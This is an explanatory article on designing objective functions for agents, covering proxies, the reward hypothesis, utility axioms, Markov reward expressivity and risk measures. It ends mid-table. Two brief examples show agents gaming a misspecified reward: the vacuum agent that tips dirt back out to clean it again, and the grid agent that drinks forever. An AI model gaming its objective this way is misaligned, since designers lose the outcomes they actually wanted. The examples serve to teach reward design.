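# Choosing objective functions and performance measures for agents when the intended behaviour is hard to specify

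## What is an objective function, and why is it hard to choose one?

An objective function is the quantity that designers build or train an agent to maximise or, in some fields, minimise. An agent here is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, a program that plays Go or a self-driving car. Designers have to decide what counts as doing well and express it in a form that a computer can calculate. For Go, they can simply count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Driving is harder because they must find a rule that turns many attributes into one number. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists attributes that range from travel time and fuel to the effects on pedestrians and the climate.

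Several fields use objective functions under different names. Control engineers minimise a cost, decision theorists maximise utility, and researchers in evolutionary algorithms maximise fitness. In each case, the number ranks possible behaviours. If that ranking differs from the designer's own, better optimisation won't fix the mismatch, because even a perfect algorithm only finds the behaviour that ranks highest.

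The word "objective" is often used for both the performance measure and the objective function. The performance measure is the standard by which the designer judges the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent has access to it. The objective function is the quantity that the agent's choices or its training optimise. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig define the performance measure over the states of the environment and exclude the agent's own view of its success, because an agent that graded itself could earn a perfect score by deceiving itself.

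### Policies, trajectories and returns

Much of the work on this subject uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent improves its behaviour through experience and numerical feedback. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its chances of each action, in every situation. Following a policy produces a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions that results. A reward function assigns a number to each step of the trajectory, and the return is the sum of those numbers, usually with later rewards discounted:

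G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, and the quicker route scores slightly higher. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. We can also read γ as an assumption that the task has a 1 − γ chance of ending at the next step. On that reading, an agent that acts ten times a second with γ at 0.95 has a horizon of about two seconds, which is very short for a car. The designer chooses γ, as Murphy notes, as well as the rewards, and both are part of the objective.

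Because chance affects what happens, one policy can produce many different trajectories. The usual objective is therefore the expected return, J(π) = E[G(τ)], which is the average return over these trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. If the return is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning.

Later sections also use utility functions, risk measures and regret. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that their expected value reproduces a preference relation, which is a ranking of outcomes or of lotteries over outcomes. A risk measure turns a distribution of outcomes into one number, often giving bad outcomes extra weight. Regret is how much less the agent obtained than the best alternative would have obtained.

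### Why the objective may differ from the measure

Using a good performance measure as an agent's objective often fails because many such measures are sparse, giving 1 for success and 0 for anything else. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) starts from this problem. An untrained agent hardly ever succeeds, so nearly all its attempts receive the same score, and a learning algorithm cannot tell a near miss from a complete failure. Designers then substitute a dense reward, which gives feedback at many more steps.

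One test case is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The performance measure counts the steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a 0.1 chance of becoming thirsty. Drinking adds nothing to the measure directly, but no agent can score well for long without it. Agents can often learn from this sparse signal, but many algorithms learn faster if they are also rewarded for not being thirsty. This extra reward has to be modest. If being hungry but not thirsty is rewarded at least as much as being fed, the policy that maximizes reward is to walk to the water and stay there drinking, and the performance measure falls to zero.

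So a designer can have good reason to make an agent optimise something other than the measure used to judge it. A formal version of this separation uses an outside "fitness" to score the reward function itself. But with every such substitution, the agent may do well on what it optimises and badly on the designer's own measure.

### A small driving example

Suppose that a car must commit itself to a way of driving before anyone can tell whether the road ahead is clear. The road is clear with chance 0.9 and obstructed with chance 0.1. Three policies are available, with these returns:

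| Policy | Road clear (0.9) | Road obstructed (0.1) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 4 | −5 | 3.1 |
| Fast | 10 | −50 | 4 |

The cautious policy has an expected return of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−5) = 3.1, and the fast policy has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. An agent that maximises expected return therefore drives fast. Other measures applied to the same table will lead to a different choice.

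The parked and fast rows come from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), which uses them to show how a reward function ranks gambles as well as certain outcomes. The cautious row is not from that paper, and its numbers are illustrative. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, put the same gamble beside a human ranking and mark the two as mismatched. That seems right, since few passengers would accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash to get somewhere.

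A designer who agrees with the passengers could fix the example by changing the numbers. If a crash scores below −59, fast ranks below cautious, and if a crash scores below −90, fast ranks below parked as well. The designer could instead keep the numbers and replace averaging with a measure that gives more weight to the bad case. Both the numbers in the table and the rule for combining them are choices, and the table doesn't show which one was wrong.

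### Four sources of difficulty

Some of what designers want can't be measured directly. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose that the designer list the aims of a task and ask why each one matters. Avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, which a clock can measure. Driving smoothly matters because it spares passengers discomfort, which no instrument measures, so the designer has to use something like a satisfaction score instead. A substitute measure of this kind is called a proxy. Poole and Mackworth, in *Foundations of Computational Agents*, give examples from public policy, such as using student ratings to measure teachers' effectiveness and rearrests to measure the risk of reoffending. They warn that an agent that optimises a proxy may not optimise what people want.

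A second difficulty is that nobody can list in advance all the situations an agent will meet. Russell and Norvig chose an automated taxi as their main illustration partly because circumstances on the road can combine in unlimited ways. One of the published reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined penalises changing lanes. This looks sensible in ordinary traffic, but it also discourages the car from moving to the lane further away when a pedestrian at the roadside starts behaving erratically. The table above has the same weakness, because it has columns for a clear road and an obstructed road but none for the case in which the parked car is blocking an ambulance.

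People can also recognise good behaviour that they are unable to define. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes part of the difficulty of reward design to the user having only an implicit understanding of the objective. Language models are the clearest example. Knox's slides describe a chatbot in reinforcement learning terms, with the prompt as the observation and the reply as the action, but show only question marks for the reward. People can still say which of two replies is better, so developers train on such comparisons and on examples of good replies. Murphy gives an example from the video game Minecraft, where the task is to shear a sheep for its wool. Anyone watching can tell whether the sheep has been sheared, but it is hard to write a test for this in terms of a single state of the game. The researchers who built the MineDojo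 simulator trained a model on a large collection of videos paired with text, and used its output as the reward.

Finally, aims conflict. The taxi should be safe, fast, legal, comfortable and profitable, but it cannot maximise both speed and safety. Passengers, the taxi company, regulators and residents along the route would also weigh these aims differently, and Knox and colleagues add that the right weights may vary with the region in which the car drives. Poole and Mackworth argue for making such trade-offs explicit, using the example of spending money to protect schools from earthquakes. Many officials are reluctant to trade money against children's lives explicitly, but Poole and Mackworth argue that those who avoid doing so tend to undervalue the lives. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes up a proposal to keep the aims apart as a list of separate rewards, but this postpones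 the weighing, because the car must still choose one action at a junction.

### Measuring what is wanted

The best-known advice on the subject comes from Russell and Norvig. They imagine a vacuum-cleaning agent whose designer measures performance by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The agent can maximise this by cleaning up the dirt, tipping it back onto the floor and cleaning it up again. A better measure awards a point for each clean square of floor at each moment. Their general rule is to design measures according to "what one actually wants in the environment" rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook is the standard one on reinforcement learning, give nearly the same advice.

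Rewards should measure results rather than behaviour because a rule about behaviour, such as the penalty for changing lanes, depends on the designer's beliefs about which behaviour leads to good results, and it still applies where those beliefs are false. A measure of results doesn't depend on those beliefs. Designers still reward behaviour, however. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found that 13 rewarded some favoured style of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or steering straight. Booth and colleagues observe that Sutton and Barto themselves depart from the principle when they add a bonus for exploration to the reward of one of their own agents.

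Yet a designer who follows the advice exactly still has most of the choice to make. Russell and Norvig acknowledge this with the example of two cleaning agents that achieve the same average cleanliness, one by doing a mediocre job all day and the other by cleaning energetically between long breaks. The advice doesn't determine which is better, and they liken the choice to one between a reckless life of highs and lows and a safe, dull one. The same is true of the driving table. Every entry scores a result rather than a style of driving, so all three policies satisfy the advice, and the designer must still choose between fast and cautious driving.

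Choosing an objective function also means deciding which results to count. Russell and Norvig describe a vacuum agent that cleans its square if it is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. They claim that no agent has a higher expected score if only clean squares count. If each movement also loses a point, the same agent does badly because it keeps moving between two clean squares. Whether movement matters depends on what the owner cares about, and the advice assumes that the owner knows this.

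### Three ways of defending a choice

The advice leaves so much open that a designer needs other grounds for choosing a measure. The literature describes three: axioms, experiment and elicitation.

In an argument from axioms, one states conditions that any sensible ranking should meet, such as ranking A above C if A ranks above B and B above C, and then proves which measures satisfy them. For the car, such arguments can help determine how to combine the entries in the table, and in particular whether to average them, but not what the entries should be. Scoring a crash at −50 or at −90 can satisfy the same axioms, but the car will drive differently depending on which score is used.

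Researchers can compare objectives experimentally by training agents under each one. Booth and colleagues drew up 5,196 candidate reward functions for their grid of food and water, trained agents with different learning algorithms and settings, and scored each agent by the number of steps it spent without hunger. Such an experiment can show that one objective serves a given performance measure better than another. Researchers need that measure before they start, so experiments work best when the designer knows what to count and is unsure only how to get an agent to achieve it.

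Elicitation means obtaining the objective, or a check on it, by asking people for judgements, comparisons or choices. Muslimani and colleagues score a reward function by how closely its ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. Shi and Knox propose asking people to compare pairs of hypothetical drives, and using each answer to narrow the range of possible weights for time, cost and comfort. Health services in several countries allocate treatment using an elicited utility, the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year of healthy life as 1 and death as 0. Other conditions are scored by asking people to compare them with lotteries between those two extremes. The answers depend on who gives them. Poole and Mackworth note that most sighted people would give a year of blindness a low score, and a health service that used that score would in effect value blind people's lives less than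 sighted people's.

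## Can every goal be written as a reward to maximise?

Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that a designer can express any goal as a reward. Richard Sutton stated this assumption precisely in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that having any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives as it acts. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, combine this with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

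Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is a policy that the designer wants the agent to follow, the hypothesis is true, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, because the designer can give +1 for every action that agrees with the policy and −1 for every other action. But a designer who could list the right action for every situation would have little need for the agent to learn. Specifying only the best policy also leaves the others unranked. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the example of a small grid with a goal square and a square on fire. The task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves its starting square. Learning agents behave imperfectly much of the time, so it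 matters how imperfect behaviour is ranked.

For this reason, several researchers treat a goal as a preference relation over everything that might happen, and ask which of these relations a reward can reproduce.

### Four axioms and a theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, answered a simpler version of this question in the 1940s. They considered lotteries, which give each of several outcomes with some probability. Write A ≽ B if A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B if the two are equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise. A preference relation is rational in their sense if it satisfies four axioms:

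| Axiom | Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A | Having no view on how two lotteries compare |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for p above 0 and below 1 | Letting a prospect common to both lotteries change their order |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p | Outcomes so good or so bad that no probability can offset them |

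Completeness allows indifference, the judgement that two things are equally good. Transitivity is the least disputed of the four axioms. The usual argument for independence uses the example of a coin that someone has tossed but not yet revealed. If it landed heads, you get C whatever you chose. If it landed tails, you get whichever of A and B you chose, and you prefer A. So you should choose A, whatever C is.

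Independence nevertheless excludes some goals that sound sensible. In the driving example from the previous section, suppose a regulator caps the chance of a crash at 5 per cent, and the designer wants the highest expected return within that cap. Fast driving crashes with probability 0.1, which exceeds the cap, so cautious driving ranks above it. Now suppose a fair coin flip determines whether the car drives or stays parked. Fast driving then crashes with probability 0.05, which is within the cap, and has an expected return of 2, against 1.55 for cautious driving. The order has reversed, although the coin flip added the same chance of staying parked to both options. Bowling and colleagues use a reversal of this kind to show that maximising one reward subject to a limit on another can violate independence. They also show that it can violate continuity.

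A passenger who would accept no risk of a crash, however small, for a quicker trip also violates continuity. Let A be the quick trip, B the slow trip and C the crash, and consider a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The passenger prefers B to the gamble whenever p is below 1 and prefers the gamble when p = 1, so no value of p makes the passenger indifferent between them.

The utility theorem states that a preference relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that:

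- A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and
- the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. The proof constructs it by giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which a person would be indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

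With this construction, a passenger can check the numbers in the driving table against their own preferences. Fast driving has an expected return of 4, which is also the score for a cautious trip on a clear road. The table therefore implies that the passenger is indifferent between a certain cautious trip on a clear road and a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of a crash and a quick trip otherwise. If a passenger satisfies the axioms but prefers the cautious trip, their utilities differ from those in the table, and the designer can correct the numbers and keep the averaging.

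### Why the four axioms do not give an ordinary reward

An agent that acts repeatedly produces a history, a sequence of observations and actions. If the outcomes in the theorem are histories, a rational designer has a utility for each one. We can turn these utilities into rewards by paying the agent, at each step t after a history h, the amount by which that step changes the utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

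Here h·t is the history h followed by the step t. If the empty history has utility 0, the rewards along any history add up to its utility, so the hypothesis holds with no further assumptions.

This reward depends on the whole history. With two possible steps at each moment, there are more than a million different histories of twenty steps, and the designer needs a number for each. The same step can also be good after one history and bad after another. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe an agent that can reach the same place by either of two roads, and whose preferred road out depends on which one it took. The four axioms allow this. Such an agent must remember its entire past to act well.

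Standard algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. To get one, preferences have to satisfy a further condition.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues supply that condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the lottery A with the step t placed in front of every history. The axiom requires that each step t has a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that for all A and B:

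1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

The formula is easier to read in terms of utilities, where it becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

So placing a step before two futures multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t), whatever the futures are. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom with lotteries because a preference relation contains no numbers to subtract. When γ(t) is 1, each lottery is a fair coin toss. Suppose the toss decides whether you take a pleasant journey or a dull one, and one of the two journeys begins with a minute's wait. The axiom then requires you to be indifferent about which journey has the wait.

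Their Markov reward theorem states that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if its utility function has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

with a utility of 0 for the empty history. The derivation is short. Put the empty history in place of B in the equation above, and it becomes u(t·A) − u(t) = γ(t)u(A). Then call u(t) the reward for t.

A two-step drive illustrates the formula. The car waits at a red light, with a reward of −1 and a γ of 0.9, and then arrives, with a reward of 10. Arriving has a utility of 10, because nothing follows it, so waiting and then arriving has a utility of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. We can check the axiom by taking arrival as A and the empty history as B. The left-hand lottery is worth (8 + 0.9 × 0)/1.9 and the right-hand one is worth (−1 + 0.9 × 10)/1.9, both about 4.2.

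The same calculation in reverse shows how preferences determine the discounting. Suppose a passenger's choices between lotteries imply a utility of −1 for waiting, 10 for arriving and 8 for waiting and then arriving. Then γ for the wait must be (8 − (−1))/10 = 0.9. If the passenger had valued the whole drive at 9, γ would be 1, and waiting would subtract a point without reducing the value of arriving. A designer who knows the preferences therefore cannot choose the discount factor separately. The preferences also determine which of the standard objectives applies. If γ is 1 for every step, the objective is the undiscounted sum of rewards. If γ is the same number below 1 for every step, it is the usual discounted return. A γ of 0 marks the end of an episode, because nothing that happens afterwards affects the utility.

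The passenger's answers may also be impossible to represent with a Markov reward. This happens if comparing one pair of destinations gives a discount of 0.9 for the wait and comparing another pair gives 0.7. When a Markov reward does exist, Bowling and colleagues' algorithm recovers it and the discounts. The algorithm sorts short histories and, for each one, finds the gamble between the best and worst histories that the passenger would value equally.

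The designer's observations can differ from the agent's. For example, a company may judge its taxis partly on complaints that the taxis never receive. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by applying the axioms to what the designer observes and sending the resulting reward to the agent.

### Does rationality require discounting?

The theorem allows a different γ for each step, whereas most reinforcement learning uses a single discount factor. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) argues that people have always used a single factor for practical reasons and that nobody had shown it to suit preferences in general. Pitis's counterexample is an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. The low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't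 climb back, and Pitis also gives utilities to several routes that include jumps. These utilities don't look irrational. But when he sets a reward for each move to match the utilities of the best path and the routes with jumps, using a discount factor of 0.9, the high path has a value of −30 and the middle path −20. Their order is reversed, and the same happens with every fixed discount factor below 1.

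Pitis applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to what he calls prospects. A prospect is a starting situation together with the policy that the agent will follow from there. He avoids comparing trajectories because they hide the risks that an agent ran. A fast drive on a road that happened to be clear is an excellent trajectory, though it may have been a reckless prospect. He then adds three axioms:

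- Two policies that produce the same course of events are equally good.
- The ranking of plans for what follows an action is the same before and after the agent takes it.
- What happens after a certain time matters less and less as that time recedes.

He uses these to derive a reward and a multiplier for each combination of situation and action. The multiplier may exceed 1 at some steps, as long as there is discounting in the long run.

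Bowling and colleagues keep their multiplier at or below 1. Earlier economists had an argument for doing so, which assumed that utilities are bounded. If a step had a multiplier above 1, repeating it before some valuable future would make the utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that the argument relies on sequences that may be impossible. For example, a chess program doesn't need a utility for playing the same opening move forever.

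Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive nearly the same formula by adding only one axiom to the original four. Their memorylessness axiom states that if one future is better than another, it remains better when the same past precedes both. This rules out inconsistencies such as preferring $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, once the 100 days have passed, taking the $100 rather than waiting another day. The result is a reward and a positive multiplier for each step, with no upper limit on the multiplier. To get the plain sum of rewards in Sutton's hypothesis, they need a stronger axiom called additivity, which fixes every multiplier at 1. Bowling and colleagues show that their own axiom matches memorylessness if γ may take any positive value and additivity if γ is always 1.

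So rational preferences require a multiplier for each step, but it can vary from step to step, and on two of the three accounts it need not be below 1. A designer who uses one discount factor throughout also assumes that waiting at a light and driving through a village reduce the importance of the rest of the journey by the same proportion.

How much this matters depends on how well the agent learns. Pitis proves that for any fixed discount factor below 1 there is a reward function under which the best policy stays best and has the right value. Inferior policies may still be ranked in the wrong order, as in the cliff example, and a complex agent may never learn the best one. A small error in eliciting the discount factor also causes a large error in the objective. For example, raising the factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10 per cent.

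### Goals that no Markov reward can express

Abel and colleagues look for counterexamples to the hypothesis. They consider three ways for a designer to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. For each way, they prove that some tasks can't be expressed with any Markov reward.

One of their counterexamples can be restated with a delivery van that drives back and forth forever between junctions A and B. It can turn left or right at each junction, and either turn leads to the other junction. To spread the noise between two neighbourhoods, the designer wants the van to turn one way at A and the other way at B, and doesn't mind which. The acceptable policies are left–right and right–left, and the unacceptable ones are left–left and right–right.

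Whatever the rewards are, the van's return is the discounted total that it earns at A plus the discounted total that it earns at B. Each total depends only on the turn that it makes at that junction. So the returns of the four policies must satisfy

V(left–right) + V(right–left) = V(left–left) + V(right–right)

because both sides contain the same four totals, one for each turn at each junction. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No Markov reward can do this, whatever the discount factor. The reward scores each turn separately, and the designer cares about how the turns are related.

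Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their fifth axiom, because a right turn at B is better if the van turned left at A and worse if it turned right. Abel and colleagues give another kind of counterexample, in which the designer prefers one policy to another although the two differ only in a situation the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that policies with the same results are equally good. That assumption seems reasonable for a measure of results, but the van's task is ordinary, and it would be odd to rule it out as irrational.

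The designer can write the van's task as a reward by adding memory. If the description of the van's situation includes its last turn, the reward can be 1 for each turn that differs from it. This method works for any preference that satisfies the original four axioms, since the situation can in principle include the entire history. But if it does include the entire history, the agent never meets the same situation twice and has little chance to learn from experience. The hypothesis is most useful when a short memory is enough.

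Another remedy is to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) reports that, for any set of deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in a given state), some list of Markov rewards can pick out that set. For the van, one reward can count left turns and the other right turns, and a policy is acceptable if both returns reach 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the acceptable policies earn about 5.3 on one count and 4.7 on the other, while each unacceptable policy earns 10 on one and 0 on the other. However, such minimum levels can violate independence, as the cap on crashes did.

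Tasks like the van's, which no Markov reward can express, turned up in nearly all the settings that Abel and colleagues tested. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. The share of sets that a Markov reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the environments are tiny and the sets are random, the results don't show how often designers want tasks that a Markov reward can't express.

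Their algorithm solves a set of linear inequalities to find a suitable reward efficiently, or reports failure if none exists. They tried it on a grid with a goal and a fire, in which the agent slips sideways on 35 per cent of its moves. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A standard learning algorithm soon found one of them under the constructed reward. Under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended with policies that matched the acceptable ones slightly less well. The constructed reward had an advantage because it already contained a lot of information about the right answer.

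Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a Markov reward that works in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to express the task as a reward.

According to Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) show that Markov rewards also cannot express some tasks with several objectives, some risk-sensitive tasks and some modal tasks. A modal task, such as always keeping a way back to the depot open, concerns what could happen as well as what does.

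### Seventeen ways to write an objective

If Markov rewards are too limited, a designer can look for a richer language to specify the goal. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 such languages. They say one language can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. For every pair, they determined whether each language can express the other.

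Two well-known alternatives are reward machines and linear temporal logic. A reward machine adds a small memory with a finite number of states. The memory's state changes as the agent acts and determines which reward function applies. For example, a machine that stores the van's last turn can reward alternation. Linear temporal logic replaces rewards with a formula built from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", for example "always avoid a crash and eventually arrive". The agent then maximises the probability that its trajectory makes the formula true. Each language in the following table is unable to express something that another of the 17 can.

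| Language | How it scores a policy | A limit |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of rewards | A tiny change in the policy can change the score only slightly |
| Reward machine | The same, with rewards that also depend on a finite memory | The same |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula is true | It cannot strictly rank three deterministic policies where nothing is left to chance |
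| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | It ignores differences that occur only at the beginning |
| Function of trajectories | Expected value of any number given to a whole trajectory | It cannot reward reaching a certain probability of success without also rewarding more |

The limit on Markov rewards and reward machines matters when someone wants an absolute guarantee. Suppose a car drives forever with the same small chance of crashing at every step. It will eventually crash with probability 1, so the formula "never crash" gives it a score of 0, while a car with no chance of crashing scores 1. A discounted reward gives the two cars nearly equal scores when the chance is small enough. Which measure is better depends on the purpose. The formula would not help in choosing a policy for a real car, because the risk is never exactly zero and every policy would score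 0.

Temporal logic can't rank three deterministic policies from best to worst. Where chance plays no part, each policy makes the formula either true or false, so there are only two possible scores. A designer can use the formula to separate good policies from bad ones, but not to say which of the good ones is best.

The most expressive languages avoid many of these limits because they allow almost anything, including a direct ranking of all policies. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the languages at the top of their ordering can be optimised in general. One powerful language that uses several objectives may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 10 million reward functions for 1,000 states and 10 actions. They conclude that no language is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.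 The limits on expression are theorems, but the claim about optimisation is a judgement, since they did not study how hard each language is to optimise. Their analysis also assumes that policies depend only on the current state and that any discount factor is constant, so it does not cover the varying discounts of the Markov reward theorem.

The goal in the last row of the table, wanting at least an even chance of success and not caring about anything beyond that, violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. When the number of possible trajectories is finite, an expected value over trajectories can represent preferences if and only if they satisfy these axioms, so it can't represent this goal. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether this shows that the goal is unreasonable or that the axioms are too strict.

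### Must every pair of outcomes be comparable?

People often violate the axioms, as psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented. Bowling and colleagues grant this, but they defend the axioms by distinguishing a person's goal from the behaviour with which the person pursues it. This defence works well for someone who pursues a stable goal clumsily. It is less convincing when a designer has to infer the goal from people's choices, because the inconsistent choices are then the main evidence that a goal of the required form exists.

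Completeness faces a deeper objection, since a person may violate it even after careful thought. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as mass or length. Happiness and justice may be incomparable in the same way, and a walk on the beach and eating breakfast may have no common unit of measurement. Anyone who writes a reward function has to treat all such things as comparable. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan don't recommend giving up rewards, but they want designers to know what rewards exclude. Independence also excludes many cautious objectives, which the next section discusses.

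Incomparable options differ from equally good ones, and slightly improving one option can reveal the difference. Suppose that a town can't decide whether taxis should take a quick route past a cemetery during funerals or a slower route around it. If the town considered the routes equally good, it would choose the quick one once it became a minute quicker. If the town still can't decide after that change, it hasn't ranked the routes at all, even as equals.

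The argument for completeness is that the taxi has to take one route or the other. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call the ability to compare outcomes a prerequisite of making decisions. An agent with gaps in its preferences can also make itself worse off. Suppose it holds a ticket for a version of the quick route that saves an extra minute. It swaps this for a ticket for the slower route, because it doesn't rank either route above the other. For the same reason, it then swaps the slower route for the quick route without the extra minute saved. Neither swap went against its preferences, but it has ended up with a worse ticket than it started with.

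This defence shows that the agent needs a way of choosing, but completeness requires much more. It applies to every pair of lotteries over histories, including pairs no agent will ever choose between. Pitis acknowledges that an agent only chooses between courses of action that begin from its present situation, but he justifies the wider comparisons by imagining a designer who must choose without knowing what situation the agent will be in. The agent can also avoid the harmful exchanges by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. That rule requires memory, so it fits badly with a Markov reward, but it doesn't require the agent to rank the two routes. Dropping completeness doesn't mean giving up on formal treatment, because Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without the axiom in 1962.

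The objection therefore seems right about the designer's preferences, even though the taxi must still turn. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh themselves note that an incomplete goal can usually be extended to a full preference relation in more than one way. Writing a reward function means picking one of these extensions. Where the designer had no view on how two outcomes compare, the reward function ranks them anyway, and later readers can't tell which trade-offs were deliberate and which were accidental.

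### What the axioms leave open

The Markov reward theorem derives a reward from preferences that satisfy the five axioms. Those preferences fix the discounts and allow the rewards to change only in scale. The theorem also holds in the other direction, so every Markov reward with discounts from 0 to 1 corresponds to preferences that satisfy all five axioms. It therefore can't help someone who is still deciding what to want choose among these rewards. The axioms allow a reward that gives a car a point for each pedestrian it hits, just as they allow one that takes a point away.

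A designer can learn from a violation of the axioms that no reward of the usual form will fit, and often why, as with the van that needed a memory of its last turn. But satisfying the axioms is not evidence that the reward is the intended one. The designer has to find out by other means whether, for example, a passenger would accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash for a quicker trip.

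## Should an agent maximise the average outcome or guard against bad ones?

In the driving example, an agent that maximises expected return drives fast because nine quick trips outweigh one crash. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that passengers would be happy to hear that their car, on average, does not crash. Judging each policy by its worst outcome is too cautious, since a car whose only goal was to avoid crashing would never drive. Most designers want something in between, which they can get by changing the numbers the agent averages or by replacing the average.

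### Curved utilities and risk measures

The designer can change the numbers by applying a utility function u to the return G and maximising E[u(G)]. If u flattens as the return rises, each extra point adds less utility than the one before, so a loss matters more than an equal gain. For example, with u(G) = −e^(−0.1G), staying parked has an expected utility of −1, driving cautiously −0.77 and driving fast −15.2, so the agent drives cautiously. Lowering the score for a crash, as the first section suggested, has the same effect. Either way, the agent still maximises an expected value, so its preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

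The alternative is to leave the returns alone and apply a risk measure to their whole distribution.

A curved utility has to apply to the whole return, because the utility of a sum generally differs from the sum of the utilities. In *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, Koenig, Muise and Sanner give the example of a lunar rover that must reach a target within its energy limit. The utility is 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, and no single step determines which. To plan well, the rover must keep track of the energy it has used so far.

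Exponential utilities are the only non-linear ones that let an agent choose without keeping track of the reward it has already collected. If rewards are undiscounted, e^(−θ(past + future)) equals e^(−θ·past) × e^(−θ·future), so past reward multiplies the utility of every option by the same factor and doesn't change how the options rank. But this also makes the agent equally cautious however much it has already gained. Koenig and colleagues object that people usually become less risk-averse as they grow richer, and that an exponential utility can't represent a deadline.

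Whether to use a nonlinear utility function depends partly on who bears the outcome. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recommend applying the utility to each episode's return if individual episodes matter, and to the average return if only the average over many episodes matters. With a single reward and an increasing utility, applying it to the average leads to the same choice as maximising expected return. A company that runs a million trips a year may therefore have reason to maximise expected return, while a passenger on one of those trips may not.

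### Four cautious measures

The table shows four common measures and the settings at which each policy in the driving example scores best. The measures are written for returns, so higher is better.

| Measure | Formula | Fast | Cautious | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | min G | never | never | always |
| Mean–variance | E[G] − β Var[G] | β below 0.003 | β from 0.003 to 0.43 | β above 0.43 |
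| Entropic risk | −(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θG)] | θ below 0.005 | θ from 0.005 to 0.42 | θ above 0.42 |
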